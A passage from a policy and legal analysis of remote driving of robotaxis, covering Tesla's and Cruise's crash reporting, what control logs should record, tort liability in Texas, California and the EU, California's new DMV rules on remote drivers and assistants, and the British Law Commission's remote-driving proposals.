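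Until then, people had only crash counts by which to judge the software. In February, Fortune (2026) calculated that Tesla's robotaxis had crashed 14 times in an estimated 800,000 miles, or once every 57,000 miles. It compared this with Tesla's figure for an average driver, one minor collision every 229,000 miles. The 14 included the fence crash, in which a human was driving, and several in which someone else hit a stationary Tesla. Publishing the narratives made the software look better and the remote drivers look worse.

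The change seems to apply only to the robotaxi reports. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) still relied on redacted federal records of crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance systems, which private owners use.

### How the January report misleads

Tesla described a remote driver in the narrative of its report on the barricade crash but did not enter one in the driver-type field, so someone searching the federal data for crashes under remote operation would have missed the crash.

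| | Fence, July 2025 | Barricade, January 2026 | Stump, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person moving the car, in Tesla's narrative | "Teleoperator" | "Teleoperator" | "Remote assistance operator" |
| Type of driver or operator entered | Not remote | "None" | "Remote (Commercial / Test)" |
| Automation entered | ADS engaged | ADS "Verified Engaged" | ADS "Verified Engaged" |

Under the 30-second rule, a crash can be correctly recorded as "Verified Engaged" even if the software stopped driving up to 30 seconds before impact. A car travelling at 9 mph covers about 120 metres in that time.

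"None" is much harder to defend. NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025), which defines the data fields, uses it to mean that no individual was responsible for any part of the driving task at the time of the incident. If the narrative is true, a person was steering. The form has an option for a combination of in-vehicle and remote staff, which fits a car with a safety monitor inside and a remote driver in control. Whoever filled in the form may have been thinking of the moment before the handover, but that is a guess.

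The entry itself is in some doubt because Platform Aeronaut's copy of NHTSA's data file does not match Electrek's description. According to Electrek, every Tesla report before Houston either left the field blank or listed an in-vehicle operator. A lawyer would need to settle this from NHTSA's own file, which is the authority. In both versions, Tesla did not enter a remote operator for the January crash.

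The Houston entry is stronger evidence of remote driving, but it is not proof either. Electrek interprets it as Tesla telling the government that a person elsewhere was driving the car. NHTSA's category is broader, covering anyone outside the vehicle who is "capable of providing remote driving, fallback, and/or assistance". The evidence of remote driving is in Tesla's narrative, where "they made contact with a hidden tree stump" refers to the operator. But Tesla also uses the word "assistance" there, and does not say whether the operator was steering or setting a path for the software to follow.

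Other fields in Tesla's crash reports have also been wrong. Tesla had to correct its reports of the fence crash and of a September collision with a metal chain, because neither car's air bags had gone off and neither car had needed towing. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 13781-11687* is the corrected report of the September collision. In a June 2026 report, Tesla wrote that its car "came to a stop" before an SUV reversed into it, but entered the car's movement as "Backing".

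These entries affect research as well as lawsuits. NHTSA's charts group crashes by the type of automation engaged, and *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)*, an analysis by NHTSA researcher Espeland (2026), selects crashes using the same 30-second window. A remote driver's crash therefore counts as an ADS crash. This would distort any comparison between the software's driving and a human's, though it is reasonable for some purposes, since a remote driver was needed only because the software could not continue.

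Because of the 30-second window, a company also does not seem to have to report a crash that happens a minute after a remote driver takes over, if the ADS has been off throughout. Nor does the order clearly require a correction to the January entry. The duty to file updates covers only the more serious, five-day reports, and the type of operator is not among the items that require an update. NHTSA tells companies that discover an error to contact it as soon as possible.

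### What a control log would need to show

In June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 left the road in Katy, near Houston, and crashed into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman. The driver told police that Autopilot had been on, The Next Web reported. Data from the car confirmed that a Tesla driver-assistance system was engaged. But the data also showed that the driver had overridden it by pressing the accelerator to 100%, according to the NTSB, and that the car was going more than 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit. Saying only that the system was engaged would therefore be accurate but badly misleading about who was in control.

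The driver in Katy was inside the car, so the car could record all the evidence needed to show who was in control. With remote driving, that evidence is split between the car and a workstation, and records from both are needed.

A log of a remote-driving crash should first show who had control authority at each moment. It should record when the operator asked for control, when the car granted it and when it took effect, along with anything the safety monitor did and any later intervention by the software, such as automatic braking or a limit on steering. The car's and the operator's clocks have to agree, because at 9 mph a one-second error misplaces the car by four metres and could change the apparent order of a handover and a collision.

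The log also needs to record the commands the workstation sent, the commands the car received, and how the car responded. Suppose the operator in the barricade crash said he had braked. If the workstation sent no brake command, he is wrong. If it sent one but the car received it a second late, the connection was at fault. If the command arrived on time and the brakes did not respond, the vehicle failed.

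Video used as evidence has to be what the operator saw. Recordings from the car's cameras can be much clearer than the compressed video on the operator's screen, especially at 3:44 in the morning. A jury shown the camera recording might see an obvious barricade and conclude that the operator was careless, even if the operator's screen had shown only a dark blur or a frozen frame.

Finally, the log should contain the delay in both directions, measured during the incident rather than averaged. Even a short delay can decide whether a car stops in time. A driver in the seat who takes one second to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared stops from 9 mph in about 5.4 metres. If the pictures and commands add half a second between them, a remote driver who reacts and brakes the same way needs about 7.4 metres, and would hit a pedestrian who appeared 6.5 metres ahead. The remote driver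 would not have been careless, so the inquiry should turn to the company that allowed 9 mph over that connection.

The federal order does not require such a log. The report form has a field for listing which data are available, but the public reports include no commands, operator video or delay measurements. German law already requires keepers of autonomous vehicles to store commands sent to the vehicle from outside.

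Companies can also lose data they meant to keep. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla's crash reporting because many reports had arrived months after the crashes. The agency's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) asked about database outages and about communication modules in the cars that might have kept crash information from reaching Tesla. The audit is about timely and complete reporting, not fault for any crash, but a remote-driving log would depend on the same kind of systems.

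### If the barricade crash had injured a pedestrian

Suppose a woman had been walking around the barricade that morning and the car had broken her hip. Suppose also that Tesla wrote the same narrative and entered "None" in the same field, and that the car's log showed a handover but nobody kept the commands or the operator's video. She would not know whether the operator failed to look, the picture froze, or the software interfered with the steering.

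Tesla's description of a teleoperator who "took over vehicle control" would give a plaintiff a good start, because courts generally allow a party's own statements as evidence against it. If the operator was a Tesla employee and drove carelessly, Tesla is vicariously liable. Tesla could point to "Verified Engaged" and argue that the automated driving system was the operator under Texas law. That argument would be weak, because NHTSA wrote its definition of "engaged" to decide which crashes companies must report, not who was driving.

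It is hard for her to prove carelessness without the video. The rule of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), which lets a jury infer negligence from the accident itself, is meant for such cases. It goes back to *Byrne v. Boadle*, an 1863 English case in which a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse onto a passer-by, who could not know what had gone wrong upstairs.

The rule fits well when a person drives a car from rest into a stationary barricade, but less well when software does. Jurors know from experience that careful drivers rarely do this, but there is no comparable experience of how often carefully developed software does it. So even under this doctrine, it still matters who was in control.

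The rule also requires the defendant to have controlled whatever caused the accident. If the operator worked for a contractor, Tesla and the contractor could each say the other had control. The California Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944). A patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder and could not say which of the doctors and nurses was to blame. The court allowed an inference of negligence against all of them, which in effect made them explain what had happened. Other American courts have been wary of extending that decision beyond unconscious patients, so the pedestrian could not count on it.

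Another California case, *Summers v. Tice* (1948), is the source of alternative liability. Two hunters carelessly fired towards a third, and a pellet hit him in the eye. He could not prove which gun it came from. The court held each shooter liable unless he could prove that his own shot was not the cause, because otherwise both careless shooters would escape liability.

Both hunters had fired, but the pedestrian in the barricade crash would first have to prove that both the operator and the system were at fault. Alternative liability does not apply if she can show only that one or the other must have failed. It could apply if, for example, she showed that the contractor's operator was using a phone and that Tesla knew its video link regularly froze for two seconds. Both would then be at fault, and the only open question would be which of them had made the braking late. She would also have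 to sue everyone who might have caused the injury. In *Gaulding v. Celotex* (1989), an asbestos case, the Texas Supreme Court refused to apply the rule where the claimants could not bring all the possible wrongdoers to court.

If Tesla employed the operator, a victim doesn't need alternative liability, because Tesla would pay whether the operator or the software was at fault. Victims are therefore better off, in this respect, when a robotaxi company employs its remote staff directly.

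Joint and several liability matters only after the pedestrian has proved fault. It lets a claimant collect the whole sum from any one of several defendants liable for the same injury, and the defendants then divide the cost among themselves. Many American states have restricted it. In Texas, a defendant is generally liable for the whole sum only if the jury assigns it more than 50% of the responsibility.

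Suppose the pedestrian's losses come to $500,000 and the jury assigns 45% of the responsibility to Tesla, 40% to the contractor and 15% to her for walking in the road. Tesla owes $225,000 and the contractor $200,000. If the contractor has no money or insurance, she loses its share. If the jury had assigned Tesla 51% and the contractor 34%, Tesla would have owed the full $425,000. Six percentage points would therefore add $200,000 to what Tesla owes, and without a log the jury has little evidence for setting the percentages. Tesla could also ask the jury to assign a share to the construction firm if the barricade was badly lit, even if the pedestrian had not sued that firm.

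Missing evidence does not automatically count against the company that should have had it. In *Brookshire Brothers v. Aldridge* (2014), the Texas Supreme Court held that a judge can usually tell jurors to assume lost evidence was unfavourable to a party only if that party destroyed it to conceal it. A narrow exception covers negligent loss that leaves the other side with no meaningful way to present its case. A company that never recorded the operator's screen has destroyed nothing, so American law gives deployers some reason to record less. However, a company with a careful operator would want the video for its own defence.

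### The European rules from 9 December 2026

Directive (EU) 2024/2853, the European Union's new product liability law, deals more directly with missing information. It replaces a 1985 directive and covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It could not apply to the Austin crash, but it could apply to the same accident in an EU city if Tesla first used the car there in 2027.

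The directive removes some obstacles found in American law. It expressly treats software as a product. It also covers products that a company puts into service itself without selling them, so Tesla could not object that it had never sold the robotaxi. The pedestrian would still have to prove a defect, her injury and a causal link between them, but she would have help with the evidence.

She would first present facts that make her claim plausible. Tesla's narrative, a police report and her medical records should be enough. The court could then order Tesla to disclose the relevant evidence it has, with protection for trade secrets, in a form she could understand. Unexplained log files might not satisfy such an order. If Tesla failed to disclose the evidence, the court would presume that the car was defective.

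If Tesla hands over everything it has and the logs still don't settle the question, a separate rule in the directive applies. The court must presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely and proof is excessively difficult, for instance because of technical or scientific complexity. Tesla could rebut the presumption. The rule would help the pedestrian much more than the Texas rules on destroyed evidence, because it applies no matter why the record is incomplete. She would still need some evidence that a defect was likely, such as earlier freezes on the same video link.

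Tesla's best reply would be that the system worked perfectly and the remote driver steered into the barricade. Whether that would succeed depends on an untested point in the directive, which counts a "related service" as a component of a product. A related service is a digital service without which the product could not perform one of its functions. The pedestrian could argue that a robotaxi that needs remote staff to get past a construction site depends on their service, so the operator's mistake is a defect in the product.

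That argument seems strong for the video link and the workstation software, but weaker for the human operator. The directive's examples of related services include a voice assistant and traffic data for a navigation system, and its drafters did not intend it to cover services in general. If a court accepted the argument for the operator as well, Tesla would be strictly liable for remote driving errors, and it would hardly matter who had control. If the court rejected it for the operator, a defect in the video link would still make Tesla liable for the whole loss, because a manufacturer cannot reduce its liability by showing that a third party contributed to the harm.

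If the operator alone was at fault, the pedestrian would have to rely on national law. In countries such as France and Germany, a pedestrian hit by a car usually has a claim that does not depend on the driver's fault and is backed by compulsory insurance, so she would probably receive compensation without ever finding out who was in control. The European Commission also proposed a separate AI liability directive, which would have helped people sue over someone's fault by adding disclosure duties and a presumption, but dropped it in 2025.

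## The Cruise crash in San Francisco and California's rules

In October 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), dragged an injured woman along a San Francisco street. The remote staff had no chance to intervene, unlike in the Austin school bus case, where a remote worker gave the car a wrong answer, and in Tesla's crashes, where a remote worker was driving. Cruise compensated the woman, but nearly all of its penalties were for what it told officials afterwards. California has since rewritten its rules, including those on remote staff.

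### The crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a street against the signal. The impact threw her into the next lane, in front of a driverless Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped with her pinned underneath.

The car sent an alert to Cruise's remote assistance centre but did not wait for a reply before moving. Its software had misidentified the crash as a side impact, according to Fortune (2024), and the car responded by pulling over, dragging the woman about 20 feet before it stopped again. She survived with severe injuries.

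Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate what Cruise had told officials, and Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) the following January. The lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors. They relied on an engineering firm, Exponent, to determine the technical causes of the crash.

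### What each party could have prevented

The Nissan's driver could have prevented all of the harm. The woman could have waited for the signal, but under California law her carelessness would only reduce her compensation.

It is harder to say whether the Cruise car could have avoided hitting her. Any driver has very little time to react when a person is thrown into the lane. Still, an attentive driver who saw a pedestrian struck in the next lane would probably brake at once, without waiting to see where she landed. With better software, the car might at least have hit her at a lower speed.

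Cruise could have prevented the dragging. Its recall filing with NHTSA, which covered 950 units of the driving software, describes a subsystem that detects a collision and then determines whether the car pulls over or stays still. Pulling over is often sensible, because a car stopped in a live lane may cause a second crash, but it is dangerous when someone may be under the car. The car had just hit a person and its software could not tell where she was, so it should have stayed still, however the software classified the impact.

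The remote staff could have prevented the dragging only if the car had waited for them. At a steady 5 mph, a car covers 20 feet in less than three seconds. In that time a worker would have had to receive the alert, load the video, understand it and send a command to stop. A stop button can't work that quickly, so the protection has to be a rule that the car stays where it is until a person releases it. Even that might have failed, because the car's cameras do not show what is underneath it, and a worker with a poor view might have told it to go ahead. The safest rule would keep the car still until somebody at the scene had looked. Checking at the scene is part of the "respond" role in Koopman's scheme. Cruise had people to fill that role, but its software moved the car before they could.

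The woman would therefore have had little reason to look for a careless remote worker in a civil claim. Her case against Cruise for the dragging was strong under either negligence or product liability. The Nissan driver's absence would have mattered less than under the Texas rule on shared responsibility, because in California any defendant at fault owes all the economic losses, such as medical bills, but only its own share of the compensation for pain and suffering. So Cruise could have owed all her medical bills even if a jury had blamed her injuries mostly on the Nissan driver.

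### What Cruise told officials

By the morning of 3 October, Cruise's leaders and more than 100 employees, including some of those who briefed officials that day, knew that the car had dragged the pedestrian. According to Quinn Emanuel, Cruise planned to play officials a 45-second video of the whole event and let it "speak for itself". In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging, though they did explain that the Nissan had caused the crash.

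Some officials did receive a full account. Cruise employees said they had shown the video without trouble to San Francisco's police, fire and transport departments that day, and had discussed the dragging with them. NHTSA had a copy within hours of its own meeting. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, gave a different account of its meeting, saying that Cruise had played only part of the video and that the DMV had learned of the dragging from another agency. A forensic review could not determine which video the DMV saw.

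Journalists saw a clip that ended just before the Cruise car hit the woman. In its statement on the findings, Cruise acknowledged that it never updated its press release after learning about the dragging. Quinn Emanuel attributed this to a "myopic" determination to correct early reports that the Cruise car had caused the crash.

Quinn Emanuel also concluded that the evidence so far did not establish an intention to mislead regulators (quoted in ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*). That finding warrants caution because the firm did not interview the regulators and its clients were both Cruise and GM. Smith (2024), a law professor who works on automated driving, points out that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but does not mention GM's.

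The omissions in Cruise's written reports are harder to excuse, because a bad connection cannot explain them. The federal crash-reporting order then in force required Cruise to report the crash within a day and update the report after ten days. Cruise left the dragging out both times and included it only in its 30-day report. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation.

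### What followed, and for whom

| Consequence | Date | Sum | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMV suspends Cruise's driverless permits | 24 October 2023 | None | Unsafe vehicles, and misrepresented safety information |
| Settlement with the pedestrian | Reported in May 2024 | Reportedly $8–12 million | Her injuries |
| Settlement with the CPUC | June 2024 | $112,500 | Incomplete and misleading information |
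| Consent order with NHTSA | 30 September 2024 | $1.5 million | Crash reports that omitted the dragging |
| Deferred prosecution agreement | 14 November 2024 | $500,000 | A false report to NHTSA |
| GM stops funding the robotaxi service | December 2024 | None | Cost and competition, according to GM |

A consent order is a settlement in which a company accepts a penalty and supervision without a trial. Under this one, Cruise also had to submit a plan for correcting its reporting and remain under NHTSA's supervision for at least two years. In a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors file a criminal charge and drop it later if the company follows the terms, in this case for three years.

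The three fines total about $2.1 million. All were for what Cruise told officials or the public, and none was for dragging the woman. Her settlement was at least three times that total, if press reports are right. But losing its permits did Cruise the most damage.

One of the DMV's two grounds for the suspension was that the cars were not safe, and it might have suspended Cruise over the dragging alone. It had suspended Pony.ai in 2021 after a much smaller crash, in which a test car hit a road divider and a sign, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for legislators. Pony.ai had a permit again by late 2022, with a safety driver on board. Cruise never regained its permit to run cars without a human driver, and a regulator has good reason to be slow to restore a permit if it believes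 the company misled it. It is unclear how much this contributed to GM's decision, since the service was also very expensive and well behind Waymo's.

The chief executive resigned, Cruise dismissed several other executives, and about a quarter of the staff lost their jobs, most of whom must have had nothing to do with the briefings. No individual at Cruise appears to have faced charges. The Nissan's driver, who caused the first collision, seems never to have been caught. No remote worker took the blame, whereas in the Austin case headlines blamed the remote worker for an incident that hurt nobody.

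There is a decent argument for punishing a misleading report more severely than a bad design. Regulators get most of their information from the companies they regulate, and they can't correct a dangerous design they don't know about. But the state thereby left payment for the design error to a private settlement. A company whose car drags someone might pay no fine if it reports the incident promptly and fully.

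### Assembly Bill 1777 and the DMV's new rules

California had begun work on new rules by then. Assembly Bill 1777 became law on 27 September 2024, and the DMV adopted regulations on 28 April 2026 that implement it and cover much else. The CPUC's separate requirements for robotaxi services did not change, according to Inside Global Tech.

The Assembly's briefing attributes the California Legislature's *California AB 1777* (2024) to complaints from San Francisco's public safety officials that robotaxis were getting in the way of emergency vehicles, so the bill was not mainly a response to the dragging. It deals mostly with emergencies. Since 1 July 2026, a company running driverless cars has had to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds, through a remote person who knows the cars' situation and can immobilise them. If officials order an area cleared, the company must direct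 its fleet to leave or avoid it within two minutes. The bill also created the notice of noncompliance, a sort of traffic ticket for a driverless car's manufacturer.

None of this would have prevented the dragging, and neither would the DMV's regulations. They require remote staff to be able to stop a car and hold it in place, which does not help when the harm is over in three seconds. A company applying for a permit must also submit a safety case, a structured argument for safety that includes how its cars respond after a crash. A DMV reviewer could object to a car that drives off after hitting someone, but the regulations do not require it to stay still until a person has checked.

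### Remote drivers and remote assistants

The California DMV's earlier rules had a single category, the "remote operator", who monitored the vehicle and might also be able to drive it. The DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* replaces this with two categories that closely follow the engineering standard J3016. The DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* applies the same requirements to commercial services.

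| | Remote driver | Remote assistant |
|---|---|---|
| What the person does | Performs some or all of the driving in real time, such as steering or braking | Gives the software information, advice or revised goals, or tells it to reach a safe stop |
| DMV permit | Individual permit | None |
| Driving licence | Valid, and held for three years | Valid |
| Driving record | At most one violation point, no at-fault injury crash, no drink- or drug-driving conviction in ten years | No requirement |
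| Training | Certified for each driving task | Certified for each type of request |
| Fatigue | Company must describe how it reduces the risk | No requirement |

Under these rules, Tesla's operator in the barricade crash would be a remote driver, and Waymo's adviser in Michigan would be a remote assistant. The boundary is still blurred in places, because a remote assistant must also be able to make the car move as an emergency official directs. The difference must be whether the person controls the movement in real time or orders it and lets the software carry it out.

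The rules are much looser for assistants, even though the wrong answer in Austin came from one. They do not limit how many cars one assistant may serve or how slow the connection may be. The company must tell the DMV how it sets staffing levels, and its safety case must give the connection's average and maximum delay. Limits on working hours apply only to remote drivers of heavy vehicles. The Assembly's briefing contrasts this with taxi and ride-hailing drivers, who may not drive more than 12 hours in a day without a six-hour break. The DMV has told legislators that a foreign driving licence counts as valid, so a company may employ its remote staff abroad.

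The duties fall on the manufacturer, which may not "allow any person" to do either job unless the requirements are met, whether that person is an employee or a contractor. A breach could help an injured person in a civil case, because California courts presume negligence when someone breaks a safety regulation and so causes the kind of harm it was meant to prevent. If a company gave a question about a school bus to an assistant it had not certified for such questions, a victim could rely on the breach instead of having to show how a reasonable control room works. The company could still argue that the lack of certification did not cause the wrong answer.

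### Restrictions short of suspension

Under the old rules, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit. In August 2023, after Cruise cars had blocked emergency crews and one had collided with a fire engine, the DMV could ask Cruise to halve its fleet but not require it. Cruise agreed. The crash with the pedestrian happened less than two months later.

The DMV can now order such a cut itself. It can also limit where, when and in what weather the cars run, or require a person on board. If there is an imminent hazard, it can impose these restrictions immediately. The company can have them lifted by submitting data showing it has dealt with the problem. These powers should make the DMV more willing to act, since having to choose between a shutdown and nothing used to discourage it. According to the Assembly's briefing, the DMV had only ever taken action against two companies.

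The DMV can still fully suspend a company's permit. It must ordinarily give 30 days' notice before suspending a deployment permit, but it can act immediately if the company has misrepresented information about the safety of its automated driving system. A company in Cruise's position would probably be suspended today as well.

### From disengagements to immobilised cars

Companies testing self-driving cars in California used to file disengagement reports, which listed each time the software failed or a test driver had to take over for safety. Companies with a deployment permit did not have to file them, so the reports left out the commercial robotaxis that most people encounter.

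The new reports replace them with counts of vehicle immobilisations, driving-system failures, hard braking during tests, and miles travelled. The DMV also now receives the full version of each federal crash report, regardless of which permit the company holds. California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) set 26 August 2026 as the start of monthly reporting for test fleets and 30 September as the deadline for commercial fleets' first quarterly reports.

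An immobilisation occurs when a driverless car stops in an active traffic lane and cannot continue until someone retrieves it or drives it, on the spot or remotely. For each one, the company must record how long the car was stuck and whether it was blocking an emergency vehicle or standing on railway tracks. It must also record whether anyone tried remote assistance and how the car got moving again, listing remote driving separately from a remote assistant's command. The companies would not give Senator Markey such figures, but California will now at least learn how often remote staff are involved in the worst breakdowns.

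The definition excludes questions that an assistant answers in a few seconds, like the one in Austin, and, read strictly, long stops from which the car eventually drives away by itself. When a power cut put San Francisco's traffic lights out on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, according to the Assembly's briefing. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times, and one spent 53 minutes on hold. Because the cars ultimately completed their trips, Waymo could argue that many of those stops were not immobilisations. The report form does have an entry for a car moved by a remote assistant's command, which suggests that the DMV wants a broader count than its definition gives. The first reports will be hard to compare unless the DMV makes clear which stops to include.

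### The notice of noncompliance

A driverless car has no driver to ticket, so under the new procedure an officer who sees one break a traffic law can issue a notice to its manufacturer. In a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice with the car's registration papers or hands it to someone the manufacturer sends. The manufacturer must pass it to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 hours if the officer marked it urgent.

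Officers could begin issuing these notices on 1 July 2026, the date given in the regulations and in California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), a memo to the industry. The Assembly's briefing gives 1 January 2026, but no officer could have issued a valid notice then. AB 1777 delayed the notices until the DMV had issued regulations on them, which it did on 28 April.

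The notices carry no fine or points, so they are less like traffic tickets than California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) suggests when it describes them as letting police "cite AV companies for moving violations". By law, a notice creates no presumption that the car is unsafe, and the company can dispute it. In practice, a notice serves as evidence. The DMV can respond by demanding video and data on steering and braking, and a run of notices could support a restriction on the permit.

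After a traffic stop, the officer does not have to send the DMV a copy of the notice, so the DMV learns of the violation from the company that committed it. That is a strange choice so soon after the Cruise crash. A company that fails to pass on a notice risks its permit, but the DMV would first have to find out that the notice existed. The gap is narrower than the Assembly's briefing suggests, because an officer who issues a notice without stopping the car must send the DMV a copy. Requiring the same after a traffic stop would close the gap with almost no extra work.

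### When a remote driver breaks the law

Suppose a robotaxi in San Francisco stops behind a broken-down lorry. A remote driver in Texas takes over, steers round the lorry and goes through a red light in front of a police officer.

The officer must confirm on the notice that the "autonomous technology was engaged", and the DMV defines a notice as covering violations in "autonomous mode", when the ADS is performing the driving task. Here a person was driving remotely, so a notice seems unavailable. The car was not in "conventional mode" either, because that requires a driver in the driver's seat. The regulations define a remote driver and list the qualifications for one, but remote driving fits neither of their two operating modes.

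The company might not win that argument in every case. AB 1777 requires only that the technology be "engaged", which could include software that holds the speed or limits the steering while a person drives. The DMV's narrower definition suggests that such software would not count, and there seems to be no ruling yet. Federal crash reports would not settle the question, because they use a 30-second window that the California notice does not have.

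The officer could instead write an ordinary ticket. The regulations define a driver as the natural person who drives or physically controls the car when it is not in autonomous mode, and that describes the worker in Texas. But a California officer normally hands a ticket to the driver, who signs a promise to appear in court. Here, the officer would have to find out who was driving and then reach that person in another state or country.

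The officer may not know that a remote driver was involved. A cabin indicator must show when the autonomous technology is engaged, but after the stop it shows the car's current state, which may differ from its state at the red light. The officer can speak to the company's remote staff, but the person who answers may not be the one who drove. The best evidence is in the company's records. California requires cars to store sensor data from the 30 seconds before a collision, but only for collisions in autonomous mode, so a crash under remote driving falls outside that rule too.

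If the ADS runs a red light by itself, the company gets a notice and no fine. The same is true if a remote assistant wrongly reports that the light is green, because the software is still driving. If a remote driver runs the light, the company may get no notice, and the worker gets a fine and a point if anyone can serve the ticket. The worker could lose the job after a second point, since a remote driver may have only one. Fining the worker is not unfair in itself, because this person was in control, unlike most of the operators in Elish's cases. But a slow connection or poor training may have contributed to the mistake, and the DMV's count would not include the company's part in it. A company could also improve its record by having remote drivers handle the difficult places.

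In such a case, the DMV can still demand information about any violation of the traffic code, with or without a notice, and it can restrict or suspend a permit over dangerous acts by a company's employees or contractors. It also has the name and licence number of every remote driver. But it has no routine way to learn of the violation. The simplest fix would be to let officers issue a notice for any violation by a car with nobody in the driver's seat, and to require the company to state within 72 hours whether the software or a person was driving.

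## British and German rules for remote driving

A remote driver who runs a red light in California may get a ticket while the company gets no notice. Britain has a detailed plan for moving responsibility from the remote driver to the company, but has not enacted it. Germany has had rules since December 2025 that treat the remote driver as an ordinary driver. German law also makes the vehicle's keeper pay for injuries regardless of fault.

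The Law Commission's *Remote Driving* (2023) sets out the British plan. The Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales and advises the government, was asked by the government in 2022 to look at remote driving. It received 41 written responses and changed several proposals because of them.

### Who counts as a remote driver

The Law Commission defines a driver as an individual who steers, controls speed (by braking, releasing a brake or accelerating), or watches the vehicle or its surroundings in order to step in at once if safety requires it. The British standards body's definition also covers this kind of watching. Anyone who does even a small part of the driving has all of a driver's duties, including those on insurance and children's seat belts. English courts already take this approach. In *Burgoyne v Phillips* (1983), the court held that a drunk man in the driving seat was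 driving when he released the parking brake and let the car roll 30 feet, although he had no key in the ignition and could not turn the locked wheel.

The proposals cover remote drivers who are "beyond line-of-sight", meaning that they are outside the vehicle and need an aid other than spectacles to see something that matters for safety. One company proposed a trial in which a safety driver would follow an automated vehicle in another car. The safety driver could see the vehicle and the road on either side of it, but would need a camera feed to see what was in front of it. The Law Commission counts this as beyond line-of-sight driving.

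The Law Commission follows J3016 on remote assistance and borrows two of its examples. In one, the assistant draws a new path round unannounced roadworks. In the other, the assistant tells a stopped car that the large object ahead is an empty bag it can drive over.

Several respondents doubted that driving and assisting could be kept distinct. Oxbotica, a British developer of self-driving software, argued that even someone in the driving seat of a modern car only advises its electronics. TRL, a transport research organisation, noted that if a car's minimal risk manoeuvre is simply an emergency stop, advising the car to make one looks very like braking. The Law Commission accepted that the distinction is a matter of fact and degree, for a court to decide in each case, and therefore tried to make it matter less. Under its proposals, a company would need only one licence for both activities,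 and the distinction would affect only criminal liability, not a victim's compensation.

Oxbotica also found a gap in the first draft of the definition, describing a system in which a remote worker has to flag obstacles that the software has missed but has no driving controls. Such a vehicle could not count as self-driving, because it needs a person to watch the road, yet it would have had no driver either. The Law Commission closed the gap by making the watcher a driver. Someone with no steering wheel could then be prosecuted for careless driving for failing to flag an obstacle in time, whereas the industry's rule of thumb is that the computer is responsible if there is no wheel. Waymo's adviser in the Austin school bus case would still be an assistant, because the adviser answered one question and was not watching the car.

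### The gap in British law

British law does not require a driver to be inside the vehicle. The closest rules to such a requirement are in the Road Vehicles (Construction and Use) Regulations 1986. Regulation 104 forbids anyone to drive from a position that does not give proper control and a full view of the road ahead. Most respondents thought a screen could provide the view, but they were unsure about control. Trilvee, which was trialling remote driving to deliver hire vehicles, said its vehicles brake to a stop automatically if the signal deteriorates. The connection may return within a few hundred milliseconds, but until it does the company may be breaking regulation 104. Regulation 107 forbids leaving a vehicle unattended with its engine running. The motor industry's trade body pointed out that a remote driver can hardly stop a passer-by from interfering with a vehicle, "apart from simply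 driving away".

This uncertainty has deterred some companies, and insurers told the Law Commission that they had turned down trials. But it could also help a reckless company, because nobody checks a remote driving centre's connection, training or staffing before it opens, and the government's code of practice for trials is not legally binding.

The Law Commission's third complaint is that a remote driver whose car kills someone could face a charge as serious as causing death by dangerous driving, even if the main problem was a lost connection or a failed sensor. The employer could also be prosecuted for using a dangerous vehicle, but the maximum fine is £2,500. A prosecution under workplace safety law is possible too, but the Health and Safety Executive generally leaves road accidents to the police. Elish's moral crumple zone is about how the public sees an accident, but in Britain the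 law on road traffic offences also tends to place blame on the remote driver.

### Licensing the organisation

The Law Commission wants a licensed organisation to be responsible for every vehicle that someone drives from beyond line of sight on a public road. If a company already holds an operator's licence for self-driving vehicles, that licence would cover its remote driving. Any other company, such as one delivering ordinary hire cars, would need a licence as an Entity for Remote Driving Operation (ERDO). Driving remotely without either licence would be an offence, and the police could seize the vehicle.

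An applicant would have to show good repute, adequate finances, professional competence and operations based in Great Britain. It would also have to submit a safety case covering areas such as its network, workstations, staff training and rest, and what the vehicle does when the connection fails. Misrepresenting or leaving out safety information would be a crime. Some developers asked the Law Commission to limit this offence to deliberate acts, but the Commission wanted the same rule for remote driving as for self-driving.

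The regulator would write each company's duties into its licence. The Law Commission suggests duties to provide suitable workstations, to limit working hours, to make sure the vehicle stops safely if it loses its connection, and perhaps to record who was driving and when. Respondents disagreed on how strict these duties should be. Transport for London thought a duty to take "reasonable care" over the connection was too weak, since remote driving cannot work without one, while developers wanted a reasonable-care standard for maintenance and loading as well. The regulator could inspect control centres, impose fines and suspend or withdraw a licence. A licence would initially last five years.

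The proposals would also ban remote driving from abroad until Britain has agreements with other countries on enforcement. The Law Commission's reasons are mostly practical. If a car weaves down a British road because its overseas driver is drunk, the driver will have sobered up before anyone can arrange a breath test. British inspectors could not visit the control centre, and extradition is slow and sometimes impossible. Starship, which runs small delivery robots, suggested requiring a foreign company to keep some presence in Britain. That would give a court somebody to fine, but it would not make breath tests any quicker to arrange.

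### Compensation when nobody can show what failed

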